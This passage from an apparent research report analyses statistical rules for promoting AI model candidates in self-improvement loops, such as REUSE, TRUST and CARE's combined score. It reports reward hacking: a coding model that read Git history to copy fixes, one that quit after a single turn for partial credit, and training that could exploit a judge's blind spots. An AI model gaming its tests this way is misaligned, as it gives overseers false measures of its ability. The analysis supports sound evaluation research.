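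AGO's gate uses the test results to estimate the probability that a candidate is really more than 3 points worse than the incumbent. Its stricter profile promotes the candidate if this probability is below 40%, sends it to a human reviewer between 40% and 80%, and blocks it at 80% or more. The default profile starts human review at 50%. The table compares the stricter profile with plain comparison at the same 3-point tolerance. The last row uses a bell curve to estimate the results for the same simulated candidates under the non-inferiority rule described earlier. That rule in effect requires the probability to be below 5%.

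| Rule and number of test cases | 5 points worse, promoted | Unchanged, promoted | 5 points better, promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison, 50 | 38.1% | 67.9% | 89.7% |
| AGO's stricter profile, 50 | 34.5% | 60.7% | 85.1% |
| Plain comparison, 200 | 29.3% | 82.1% | 99.8% |
| AGO's stricter profile, 200 | 22.2% | 76.2% | 99.4% |
| Non-inferiority, 50 and 200 | about 3% and 1% | about 11% and 22% | about 36% and 83% |

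Worse candidates make up a slightly smaller share of promotions under the stricter profile than under plain comparison. If a developer tested equal numbers of worse, unchanged and better candidates on 50 cases, the share would be 19.5% under plain comparison and 19.1% under the stricter profile. With 200 cases, the shares would be 13.9% and 11.2%. Increasing the test from 50 to 200 cases therefore reduces the share more than switching to the stricter profile does.

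Across all test sizes, the default profile promoted 29.8% to 43.9% of the worse candidates, about as many as plain comparison did. The two rules are nearly the same because, when uncertainty is roughly symmetrical, the probability of a real loss above 3 points falls below 50% at about the point where the measured loss falls below 3 points. Lowering the probability limit from 50% to 40% requires only slightly stronger evidence.

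The non-inferiority rule stops nearly all the worse candidates, but with 50 cases it would also hold back almost two thirds of the better ones. AGO's stricter profile, also with 50 cases, delays far fewer of the better candidates, sending 13.5% to a reviewer and blocking 1.4%. It also sends 40.8% of the worse candidates to a reviewer, so its protection depends largely on what reviewers do next, which the simulation did not include.

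### When one gain pays for another loss

Many rules add several measures together. In CARE, a candidate first handles 559 simulated customer conversations. Its accuracy A is the percentage of conversations in which it takes the required steps, does nothing prohibited and leaves the order in the right state. An external language model then inspects the same conversations for errors in service, language and policy. The percentage with a confirmed error is the bad-case rate R. The combined score is

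S = ½ [A + (100 − R)]

A candidate must score at least as high as the version in service. It must then perform well enough in a comparison with GPT-5.4 on live traffic, and a person must approve it.

In the formula, a 1-point gain in accuracy offsets a 1-point rise in the bad-case rate. If accuracy rises by 4 points and the bad-case rate by 3, the score rises by half a point, and the candidate passes this stage with about 17 more bad cases among the 559 conversations. Jiang and colleagues deliberately chose a combined score so that a larger gain on one measure could outweigh a small loss on the other. Accuracy can't rise above 100%, which limits how many bad cases it can offset. But the project's first model had an accuracy of 93.0% and a bad-case rate of 6.42%, so a perfectly accurate successor could have a rate of 13.4%, more than double, and still tie with it.

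The actual trades were smaller:

| Version | Accuracy | Bad cases | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.00% | 6.42% | 93.29 |
| V1 | 93.12% | 4.35% | 94.39 |
| V2 | 94.58% | 4.72% | 94.93 |
| V3 | 95.30% | 4.47% | 95.42 |
| V4 | 95.17% | 4.11% | 95.53 |
| V5 | 94.10% | 1.97% | 96.07 |

V2 had more bad cases than V1, and both V4 and V5 were less accurate than their predecessors. A rule that forbade any loss on either measure would have rejected all three. The combined score never fell, and by V5 the bad-case rate was less than a third of its initial value, so the trade-offs did no obvious harm overall. Some of the differences are too small to mean much. V4's combined score was 0.11 higher than V3's, or about two fewer bad cases and one fewer successful conversation.

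The combined score also did not track user satisfaction. V1 scored better than V0, but it trailed GPT-5.4 by 8.0 points in user satisfaction, compared with 4.6 for V0. Ratings were sparse and the versions served in different weeks, so the wider gap may be due to chance. Despite the gap, V1 became the starting point for V2.

Combining measures can catch a model that does well on one measure and badly on another. Jiang and colleagues trained a version of V4 to prefer corrected replies over faulty ones, but the failed candidate began handing customers to human staff in its first turn. Its bad-case rate was only 1.88%, because it did so little that could go wrong, and its accuracy was 15.1%. A rule based on bad cases alone would have favoured this model over V5, but its combined score was 56.61. A separate minimum standard for each measure would also have stopped it, without letting high accuracy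 offset a high bad-case rate.

GUARD's rule counts harm task by task. Let G be the sum of all improvements across N tasks and H the sum of all losses, ignoring losses small enough to be noise. The average score changes by (G − H) / N, and the rule promotes an edit only if this change exceeds H / N. In other words, it requires

G > 2H

so improvements must add up to more than twice the losses. Suppose three tasks out of ten gain 20 points each and one loses 25. The gains total 60, which is more than twice 25, and the edit passes. If the one task loses 35 points instead, the rule rejects the edit, although the average still rises by 2.5 points. It would also reject a trade of 4 points gained for 3 lost, which CARE's formula accepts.

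Developers can make GUARD stricter by limiting the number of tasks on which scores may drop. If the limit is zero, the rule rejects any edit that lowers a task's score by more than noise. When scores drop on only a few tasks, the system tries once to narrow the new instruction by adding a condition for when it applies, then scores the edit again.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the average score on the tasks used by the gate can't fall from one round to the next. But the system's own reviewer assigns this score, and if the tasks change between rounds, the guarantee holds only within each round. The guarantee also covers only the average, so unless the developer forbids all losses, the same task can get worse in every round as long as the others gain more than twice what it loses.

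### How faults reach the next model

After promotion, a model can influence its successors by supplying their starting weights, writing their training data or grading their answers. The first two belong to the transmission term of the Price equation because they affect how closely a new version resembles the old one.

In CARE, each version starts from the previous version's weights, and the training method preserves behaviour that nobody has identified as faulty, including bad habits that the inspection has missed. A frozen copy of the old model acts as a teacher. For each error found in live conversations, the teacher receives a diagnosis and a verified correction, which the model in training does not see. Training then moves the model's word probabilities towards the teacher's. Where the extra information makes no difference, the teacher predicts what the old model would have, so there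 is little to learn. This keeps the model stable. When Jiang and colleagues instead trained V4 to copy the same corrected replies directly, it broke down and produced one tool call after another.

Latif and colleagues also used a pull towards the old weights when they tried to make VibeThinker-3B safer. At each step, they changed the weights θ according to

θ_new = θ + αg − αλ(θ − θ₀)

Here g is the direction that improves the reward, α is the size of the step, θ₀ is the starting model and λ sets the strength of the pull. The share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9% with the pull and to 13.8% without it. Accuracy on a mathematics test barely changed, from 93.0% to 92.5%. Staying close to the old model helped in this case, perhaps because it preserved some existing safety behaviour. The same pull would tend to preserve any fault that the reward did not cover.

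A model can still behave badly after its training data has been carefully screened. The first CARE model learned from conversations that GPT-5.4 had handled in service. Jiang and colleagues removed those with detectable mistakes, along with known bad patterns such as stock phrases about being online. The model still had a bad-case rate of 6.42%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4 and 5.59% for the open model they had started from. They argue that good examples teach a model the normal procedure but not how to avoid the errors it makes when acting on its own.

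A model may also pass a trait to another model through unrelated data, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then trained a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal and made cat puns, though its training data never mentioned cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) later showed it in a Gemma model.

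If this happens in ordinary development, filtering the training data for signs of a fault can't be relied on to keep the fault out. How general the effect is remains unclear. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a way of further training a model with less computation by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. The GPT results can't show whether the effect depends on LoRA, because OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains customers' models. A promoted model can also pass on habits more openly. When it writes examples for its successor, as Copilot's strongest checkpoint did, any habit that the checks on those examples don't cover becomes part of the training data.

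Old faults can also return when developers replace their tests. CARE generates a new simulation test whenever the company changes its service policy, and it tests candidates only against the current policy. This keeps the test relevant, but a case that once exposed a fault may be dropped when its policy changes. A fixed collection of known failures, like Copilot's 19-case test, can catch an old fault that returns, but it will miss new ones.

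A grader's errors during training can give a model faults that the same grader then misses in testing. In the experiment with VibeThinker-3B, Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers during training and also judged the main test afterwards. Suppose a model gives 15 openly harmful answers and 5 subtly harmful ones in every 100, and the judge recognises only the open ones. If training turns 6 of the open answers into subtle ones, the measured rate of harmful answers falls from 15% to 9%, while the true rate stays at 20%. A test with the same judge would show an improvement, however many prompts it contained.

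There is no evidence that this happened to VibeThinker-3B. A different training method with the same scoring scheme left the unsafe rate almost unchanged at 15.2%, so training on the judge's scores did not guarantee a better result. But that comparison can't show whether the successful method made the model safer or exploited the judge's errors. Latif and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that agreement among their additional judges is not independent confirmation. Their result also comes from a single training run, and they had already used the 200 test prompts to check earlier exploratory runs.

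The problem is greater when the same scores are used to pick a candidate and to approve it. In one of GUARD's test suites, a reviewing model scored the incumbent and the candidates in one pass, and those scores determined both which candidate won and whether it replaced the incumbent. The gate approved all 24 winners. They may all have been improvements, but the gate did not check this independently.

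Jiang and colleagues keep the in-house model out of the inspection because a model that diagnosed its own failures would reinforce its errors. They also train and test on separate conversations. But they use the same inspection procedure to find errors for training and to calculate the bad-case rate for promotion, so a kind of error that the procedure consistently misses will neither lead to a correction nor raise that rate. The simulation is a partly separate check because it records what happens to each order. If a model falsely tells a customer that it has issued a refund, the record will show that no refund was made.

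## Repeated selection on the same test

When a developer repeatedly uses the same test cases to choose between candidates, scores can rise even if the candidates do not improve. A false promotion is the promotion of a candidate whose measured gain does not appear on new cases of the same kind. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces false promotions to three sources: choosing the best of several candidates, testing many times, and designing new candidates from earlier results on the same cases.

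When the highest-scoring of several candidates is chosen, part of its lead tends to come from luck, an effect called the winner's curse. If eight candidates are equally good and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.4 points too high on average.

Each additional test is another chance to promote a worthless candidate. If a test passes 5% of worthless candidates, the chance that it passes at least one out of twenty is 64%. A search that tries eight candidates in each of 200 rounds tests 1,600 candidates, and at the same rate about 80 would pass by luck if all were worthless.

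Both problems would arise even if every round used new cases, and statisticians have standard corrections for them. The simplest is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. It fails when developers use earlier results to design new candidates. Suppose a true-or-false test has 1,000 questions and 101 programs answer at random. The best will score about 54%. The developer then reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50% and builds a new program that answers by majority vote of all 101. The new program will score about 60% on this test and 50% on any other. A Bonferroni correction for 102 tests would set the threshold at only about 55%, because it does not account for the developer's use of the test to design the program.

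Developers rarely do anything this crude, but a team that reads the scores, drops what failed and combines what worked is doing a milder version of it.

### A loop in which no candidate is better

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system proposes changes to itself and keeps those that score well, so one run may score hundreds of proposals on the same test cases. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calculates the results such a loop would show if none of its changes made the system better. In the paper's null-loop proposition, a loop scores a starting system and N proposals, and promotes a proposal whenever it scores higher than the current system. Every proposal has the same true quality as the starting system, so the scores differ only by chance errors, which are independent and follow the same continuous distribution.

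The loop promotes a system only when its score is the highest so far. Among the first i systems scored, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the probability that the latest one does is 1/i. The expected number of promotions is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1)

At the end, the incumbent has the highest of all N + 1 scores. If the errors are normally distributed, the expected gain is their standard deviation multiplied by the average maximum of N + 1 draws from a standard normal distribution. The table uses a standard deviation of 2 points.

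| Proposals | Expected promotions | Reported gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 4.0 points | 0 |
| 99 | 4.2 | 5.0 points | 0 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 6.5 points | 0 |

The resulting graph would look convincing. With 99 proposals, about half the promotions come in the first ten, so the score rises quickly and then levels off, much as it would if real improvements became harder to find.

Real loops depart from these assumptions. Candidates that answer the same questions tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors are correlated, and if the correlation were perfect there would be no promotions. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as a reference point, not a bound. They suggest that developers estimate the false gain directly by running the same loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help. Evaluating on cases not used for selection would also reveal the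 false gain, since the expected gain there is zero.

Even when a system is promoted by chance, later versions inherit its habits, and the rising score makes the promotion look justified.

### Limiting what the developer learns from a test

Two methods from 2015 address the third source of error by limiting what a test reveals. The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, releases a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best so far. A competitor who tries many small variations therefore learns little about the hidden cases. The reusable holdout, by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, draws on differential privacy, which adds random noise to answers so that they depend very little on any single case.

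Sun and colleagues take the restriction further in a promotion procedure called REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution). The developer sets aside n test cases before the search begins. In every round, a proposer, which may be a language model, offers K candidates, and REUSE compares each with the incumbent on the same n cases. REUSE then reveals to the proposer only which candidate, if any, it promoted, without scores or individual results. The proposer can use separate development data without restriction.

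The comparison is a paired sign test. Cases that both systems pass or both fail give no evidence about which is better, so the test leaves them out. Let M be the number of cases on which the two systems disagree and n₊ the number the candidate wins. A candidate that is no better wins each disagreement with probability at most one half. The p-value is the probability of at least n₊ heads in M tosses of a fair coin. For 15 wins in 20 disagreements it is 0.021, and for 18 wins it is 0.0002.

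REUSE promotes a candidate only if its p-value is below a limit that depends on the history of the search. Before round t, if there have been p promotions, they could have occurred in C(t−1, p) different sets of rounds, where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose p rounds from t−1. Each promotion could have gone to any of K candidates, which makes C(t−1, p) · K^p possible histories. Each history leads to K new comparisons. REUSE allows each of these comparisons an error probability of

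δ = α · w_t · v_p / (C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1))

Here α is the allowed chance of any false promotion in the whole search, w_t = 1 / (t(t+1)) and v_p = 1 / ((p+1)(p+2)). Each set of weights adds up to 1, so the error probabilities of all possible comparisons add up to no more than α.

Counting histories that never happened solves the problem of the majority-vote program. The proposer learns only past decisions from the test, so each possible history determines the next candidates without further reference to the test cases. Every comparison on the list is then an ordinary test of a candidate fixed in advance. If REUSE keeps the total error across the whole list below α, that bound holds whichever history the search follows.

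The drawback is that the limit, δ, shrinks very fast. With α = 0.05 and K = 8, the formula gives 0.05 × ½ × ½ / 8, or about 0.0016, in round 1. By round 50, after three promotions, there are 18,424 ways to place them and about 75 million possible comparisons, and δ is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

The smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is approximately

√(2d · ln(2/δ) / n)

where d is the proportion of cases on which the two systems disagree. This assumes that half of δ goes to the sign test. REUSE uses the other half to calculate a lower bound on the size of the gain, which it adds to a running total for auditors and hides from the proposer. With 2,000 test cases and 10% disagreement, the figures are:

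| Stage of the search | δ | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.0016 | 2.7 points |
| Round 50, no promotions so far | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 points |
| Round 50, three promotions so far | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5.7 points |

In round 1, a candidate needs to win roughly 127 of the 200 disagreements. In round 50, after three promotions, it needs to win about 157. A developer can lower the round-50 requirement to 4.9 points by choosing one candidate per round on development data and testing only that one. Using 10,000 cases would lower it to 2.6 points. Sun and colleagues also prove that, within a class of rules that promote candidates above a threshold, the requirement must rise to some extent if the rule is to withstand a proposer that adapts to its decisions.

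### REUSE in an experiment

Sun and colleagues tried REUSE on Covertype, a public dataset for predicting the type of forest on a piece of land. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes per round to a conventional classifier, such as a different model family or different settings. Each run lasted 200 rounds, and they did 30 runs for each test size. They then measured every promoted change on 50,000 further cases that no rule had used, and counted the promotion as false if the change brought no improvement there. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for a test of 2,000 cases and the second is for 10,000.

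| Promotion rule | Final true gain, points | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight, if above the incumbent | 7.04; 7.19 | 13.0; 14.2 | 75; 71 |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 6.45; 7.23 | 6.4; 8.1 | 4; 3 |
| Bonferroni correction for 1,600 tests | 2.35; 6.90 | 1.3; 6.5 | 0; 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02; 7.19 | 3.2; 5.9 | 0; 0 |

With 2,000 cases, about 19% of the promotions under the best-of-eight rule were false. Its final classifiers were still as accurate as those of REUSE, so the false promotions evidently did little lasting damage. Some may not have been false, because even 50,000 cases leave a standard error of about 0.1 points for a change that affects 5% of predictions. The stronger argument for REUSE here is that it reached the same accuracy with about ten fewer promotions per run, since each extra promotion could have brought in a change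 that nobody measured.

The Bonferroni rule's poor result with 2,000 cases is harder to interpret. The rule allows each comparison an error rate of 0.05 / 1,600, or about 0.00003. With eight candidates, REUSE's formula allows a higher rate only in the first nine rounds, and it allows a lower rate after any promotion, yet REUSE promoted more than twice as many candidates. The thresholds alone probably do not explain the difference, so the experiment is weak evidence that REUSE's way of dividing the error budget is better.

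These were small classifiers, and the guarantee depends on conditions that are harder to meet with large language models. The test cases must have had no influence on the starting system, but a language model's training data may include a public benchmark. Developers also cannot look at the failures. The Copilot teams improved their model by studying its mistakes, and under REUSE they would have needed a separate set of cases for that.

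The guarantee also covers only the average score. A candidate that wins 157 disagreements and loses 43 has improved, but the 43 new failures might all affect the same kind of user. If the candidate also flatters people more than the incumbent did, and the test doesn't measure flattery, REUSE will certify the gain and promote the more flattering model. Sun and colleagues leave the extension to safety and cost for future work.

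### What strict rules cost

Strict rules did less well when language models rewrote their own instructions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models write four new versions of an instruction in each round. A greedy rule kept the best version if it beat the current one on a fixed selection set of 16, 64 or 256 cases. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They measured true accuracy on 600 other cases and committed to their hypotheses in writing before the main runs.

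After many rounds of selection on 16 cases, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those cases than on the held-out ones. With 256 cases, the difference was 1 to 5 points. A single decision can do more harm than these averages suggest, because most rewrites after the first made the instruction worse. If a rewrite lowers the true score by 5 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the rewrite will still score higher than the current instruction 16% of the time. When it does, it will appear to have gained 2.6 points on average.

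In one set of runs, Hu and Tang restarted the loop from an instruction that was already good. This came close to a null loop because there was little left to improve. With 16 cases, the reported gains averaged 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. This stage had only four runs per condition, but four more runs also showed a large overstatement of the gains.

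Reusing the same cases partly offsets the winner's curse, because an incumbent that won by luck keeps its lucky score and later candidates must beat that inflated figure. With 16 cases, promotions against an incumbent that had won selection overstated the gain by 5.2 points on average, whereas a model of selection on fresh cases predicted 9.7. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. It makes a greedy rule more conservative than it looks, but it may also prevent a better candidate from replacing a mediocre incumbent.

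They then replaced the greedy rule with stricter ones, but none reliably improved the final instructions. One rule chose the best candidate on half the cases and promoted it only if it also won on the other half. Across 32 pairs of runs, its final instructions were 1.6 points worse than the greedy rule's, a difference that could be due to chance. A significance test at the 5% level did much worse on TREC, losing 7.4 points with the smaller Qwen model and 12.3 with the larger one. The greedy rule had gained about 14 points with each when it used 16 cases. With so few cases, a candidate needs a measured gain of at least 31 points to pass a 5% test, for example by winning five disagreements and losing none.

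REUSE would be stricter still. With 16 cases, eight candidates per round and half its error budget given to the sign test, it would require a measured gain of at least 69 points from a candidate in round 1, for example by winning eleven disagreements and losing none. After one promotion, no result on 16 cases could justify another. REUSE had no downside in the Covertype experiment because the test was large and a few big improvements were available. In Hu and Tang's experiments, a larger selection set helped more than any stricter rule. On TREC, going from 16 to 256 cases raised the true gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K, the larger set made no clear difference.

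However, a larger set takes more computation, which a developer could instead use to try more candidates. GEPA, an existing program for improving instructions, did about equally well with 16 and 256 cases because the small set let it search far more widely. But its estimates of its own gains were much less accurate with the small set. On TREC, it measured a gain of 38.8 points on 16 cases when the true gain was 19.2. Hu and Tang therefore recommend a separate check. In their loops, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused cases took about a tenth as much computation as the search and removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

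REUSE is designed to prevent even one false promotion in a run. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, accept some errors to miss fewer improvements. Their procedure, TRUST, limits the false evolution rate, which is the expected share of accepted changes that make the system worse by more than a set tolerance. In their main experiment, they set the limit at 30% and the tolerance at 10 points.

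TRUST gathers evidence by a kind of betting. It starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each test case that the candidate is not unacceptably worse than the incumbent. The stake grows when the candidate does well and shrinks when it does badly. TRUST promotes the candidate if the stake reaches 1/α_t, where α_t is the error allowance for that round. With a 30% limit spread evenly over 30 rounds, the allowance is

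α_t = 0.01 × (R + 1)

where R is the number of changes accepted so far. The stake must therefore reach 100 before the first promotion but only 50 after it. This is the reverse of REUSE, where each promotion makes the next one harder, and it follows from limiting the share of errors and not their number. A language model also adjusts the allowance before each test and gives more to candidates that look promising. The guarantee holds even if its judgement is poor.

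Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with a greedy rule and three statistical rules on two question-answering tasks and a programming task, using two language models. Of the statistical rules, PACE limits the chance of error in each decision separately, while the two versions of SGM limit the chance of any error during the whole run. The table shows the results averaged over the six combinations of task and model.

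| Rule | Final gain, points | Accepted changes that were not improvements | Real improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 50.6% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| SGM, Bernstein version | 0.0 | none accepted | 0.0% |
| SGM, Hoeffding version | 2.8 | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 14.3% |

The SGM rules show how a rule can avoid errors by accepting almost nothing. TRUST missed about six of every seven real improvements, yet its final gain was about the same as that of the greedy rule, which accepted half of them but lost some of its gains to bad changes. The 1.2-point difference between their final gains is small for five runs per combination, and the greedy rule did better in two of the six combinations. The error rates are also rough, because Gao and colleagues judged each change on 300 test examples, too few to tell a small improvement from a small loss.

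The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. It would allow nearly a third of accepted changes to cause losses of 10 points or more, and it places no limit on smaller losses. It also depends on an assumption about how much reusing test cases inflates a bad candidate's score. Gao and colleagues set the correction at 2 points of score difference per reused case and acknowledge that they have no way to estimate the right value from data. REUSE doesn't require such a guess, but only because it reveals only the decisions.

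### Why reuse often does less harm than theory allows

Researchers have reused some public benchmarks for years without the damage that the worst case would suggest. On the competition site Kaggle, teams submit models repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard, but the final ranking uses separate cases. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, meaning improvement on the public cases that does not carry over to new ones. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes the public scores as a remarkably good guide to the final order. Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell on the new images, but models that had done better on the old ones mostly still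 did better.

In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed a large collection of searches for good training settings and found no harm from overfitting in about 60% of them. In the rest, the harm was usually mild, but some searches ended with settings worse than the defaults.

One explanation is that successful methods are simple to describe. In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) proposed estimating overfitting from the length of the description an expert would need to rebuild a model. This hypothetical expert knows the field but has seen no results on the benchmark. A short description can't contain much information about particular test cases.

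In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this idea with research agents running on Claude Opus. One agent tried many ways to train a model and saw a validation score after each attempt. A second agent received the training data and a summary of at most 32 tokens, but had no access to the validation cases. Across eight datasets, the second agent came within 5% of the first agent's result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 stages of the search.

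They also ran a stricter version of the Ladder, in which the agent learned only whether each model beat the best so far, instead of receiving a rounded score. The agent did as well as with full scores, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. Feedback this sparse makes the measurement error simple to bound. If the agent makes at most 50 attempts and stops after seven improvements, the model that achieves the seventh improvement depends on one of about 14 million possible sequences of answers. With 5,000 validation cases, that model's measured accuracy is within 4.7 points of its true accuracy at 95% confidence, and a sharper calculation narrows this margin. The observed differences were between 0.0 and 1.9 points.

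The same agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation cases and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 stages, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result, often because the agent had trained on the validation cases. The second agent could not reproduce any of these 38 results from a short summary. It also failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64, so the method raises some false alarms.

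These findings are compatible with the large errors that Hu and Tang measured, because the tests differ so much in size. For a system that answers 80% of cases correctly, chance gives the score a standard deviation of 10 points on 16 cases, 2.5 points on 256 and 0.3 points on 20,000. Kaggle competitions and image benchmarks are mostly towards the larger end of this range. Tests of a model's conduct can be much smaller, like Copilot's 19 cases, so the good record of ImageNet is little reassurance for them. Fresh cases may also be impossible to collect, as *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out for data about rare or one-time events. In those cases, nobody can repeat the check that Recht and colleagues made.

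### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Selection is harder to correct for when outsiders don't know how many candidates there were. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Some companies could test several private variants at once, publish the rating of one and withdraw the others. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and ten from Google between January and March of that year. They found none from academic laboratories.

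To show the effect of luck, they entered the same model twice under different names. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so chance alone could easily explain the 17-point difference. If the margins are 95% intervals, the highest-rated of 27 identical models would on average be rated a little over 20 points too high.

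Variants also differ in real ways. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, they were rated 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The paper also simulates the benefit of private testing, but its figures are inconsistent, at about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 from 20. Part of any such benefit is real, because a developer who picks the variant that Arena users prefer will publish a model those users like better. Comparing that model with a rival's only entry is still misleading, since the rival may have had an equally popular variant that it never got to test.

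Private testing also gives developers data they can use to design the next candidate. Each variant collects questions from Arena users, and when Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, their share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, when they raised the proportion of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

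Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this interest. They first asked the site's operators about unequal treatment in November 2024. The next month the operators published a policy in which they promised to show models to users at consistent rates, but Singh and colleagues still found large differences in early 2025. They recommend a public limit on how many private variants each company can test at once, for example three, and permanent publication of every variant's score. Seeing all the scores would at least let readers judge how much of the winner's lead might be luck.

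## Candidates that score well by exploiting the test

When a test has a flaw, candidates that exploit it more often have an advantage. According to the covariance account given earlier, selection then makes exploiting the flaw more common, even if the developer never wanted this and no model intended to cheat.

Let q be the share of cases that a candidate solves properly, and x the share of its remaining cases that the flaw turns into passes. The candidate scores

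q + x(1 − q)

A candidate that solves 40% of the cases and never uses the flaw scores 40%. One that solves only 30%, but passes a fifth of the rest through the flaw, scores 44% and ranks higher. The flaw adds x(1 − q) to a candidate's score, where q is the share of cases it solves and x is the share of the rest it passes through the flaw. For the same x, this bonus is larger for weaker candidates because they have more failures to turn into passes.

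### A coding model that could look up the answers

*EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent does much of the work of training other models. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, proposes training changes, examines the results and recommends which version should become the next baseline. A person approves each training run and confirms each new baseline.

In one series of runs, the agent trained a 9-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software projects. The evaluation had 77 problems that were not in the training set. The model tried each problem eight times, and its score was the percentage of valid attempts that passed hidden tests. It scored 30.19% before reinforcement learning, and the first trained version, v1, scored 48.80%.

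The projects still contained their Git history, the record of past changes to the code, and v1 had used Git commands to look up the correct repairs. Without that access, v1 scored 31.04, so its real gain was 0.85 points. The leak had added the other 17.76 points, or about 109 of the 616 attempts. By the formula above, the leak turned roughly 26% of v1's failures into passes.

A rule based on score alone would have promoted v1 and might then have kept it for a long time. The best legitimate version, v8, scored 38.16, which was well above the 33.77 that human engineers had achieved with the same data but still below v1's inflated score. A candidate that used the leak as often as v1 did could have beaten v8 while solving only 17% of the problems itself.

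The agent noticed the leak when it examined how the model was working and found unusual Git commands and a late jump in response length. The jump may mean that v1 learned to copy repairs during training, where a copied repair would earn the same reward as a real one. In that case, closing the leak would end the reward for copying but would not remove the habit from the weights.

Chen and colleagues infer from the project's records that a score-only rule would have promoted v1, but they did not run such a rule on the leaky test. In their own system, the person who confirms promotions might have doubted a jump of 18 points. A leak that added only 3 points would have been harder to spot, since the largest genuine gain they report between successive versions was also about 3 points.

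They also rejected a candidate whose score was genuine. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 29.71 to 33.28 over 50 training steps, but its average attempt grew from about 36 turns to 76, and many attempts became repetitive. The version they kept scored 31.49. Because of the inspection, they accepted a score 1.8 points lower in exchange for better conduct, which a developer who cared only about solved problems might not have done.

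In another experiment with the smaller model, the researchers gave partial credit for correctness and reduced the reward for long attempts. Partial credit rose from 0.834 to 0.910 over 175 steps, while the share of problems solved fell from 24.7% to zero. The model had learned to stop after a single turn. An untouched program presumably still passes many of its tests, so the model could earn partial credit by doing almost nothing. A developer who chose checkpoints by partial credit would therefore have selected a model that solved no problems.

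### Grading that rewards guessing

A benchmark can reward guessing even when it grades every answer correctly. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. A model that is 60% sure of an answer can expect 0.6 points for giving it and none for saying "I don't know". Guessing scores better on average even at 1% confidence. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one reason models continue to state falsehoods confidently. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

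They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. A model with confidence c can then expect

c − (1 − c) · t / (1 − t)

for answering, and zero for abstaining. The expression is positive only when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so a guess at 60% confidence scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average. (The paper's text gives this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

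OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a shorter article about the same research, gives results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns of the table show those results with the penalties applied, and the last row adds an imaginary model that never answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
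| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| Never answers | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

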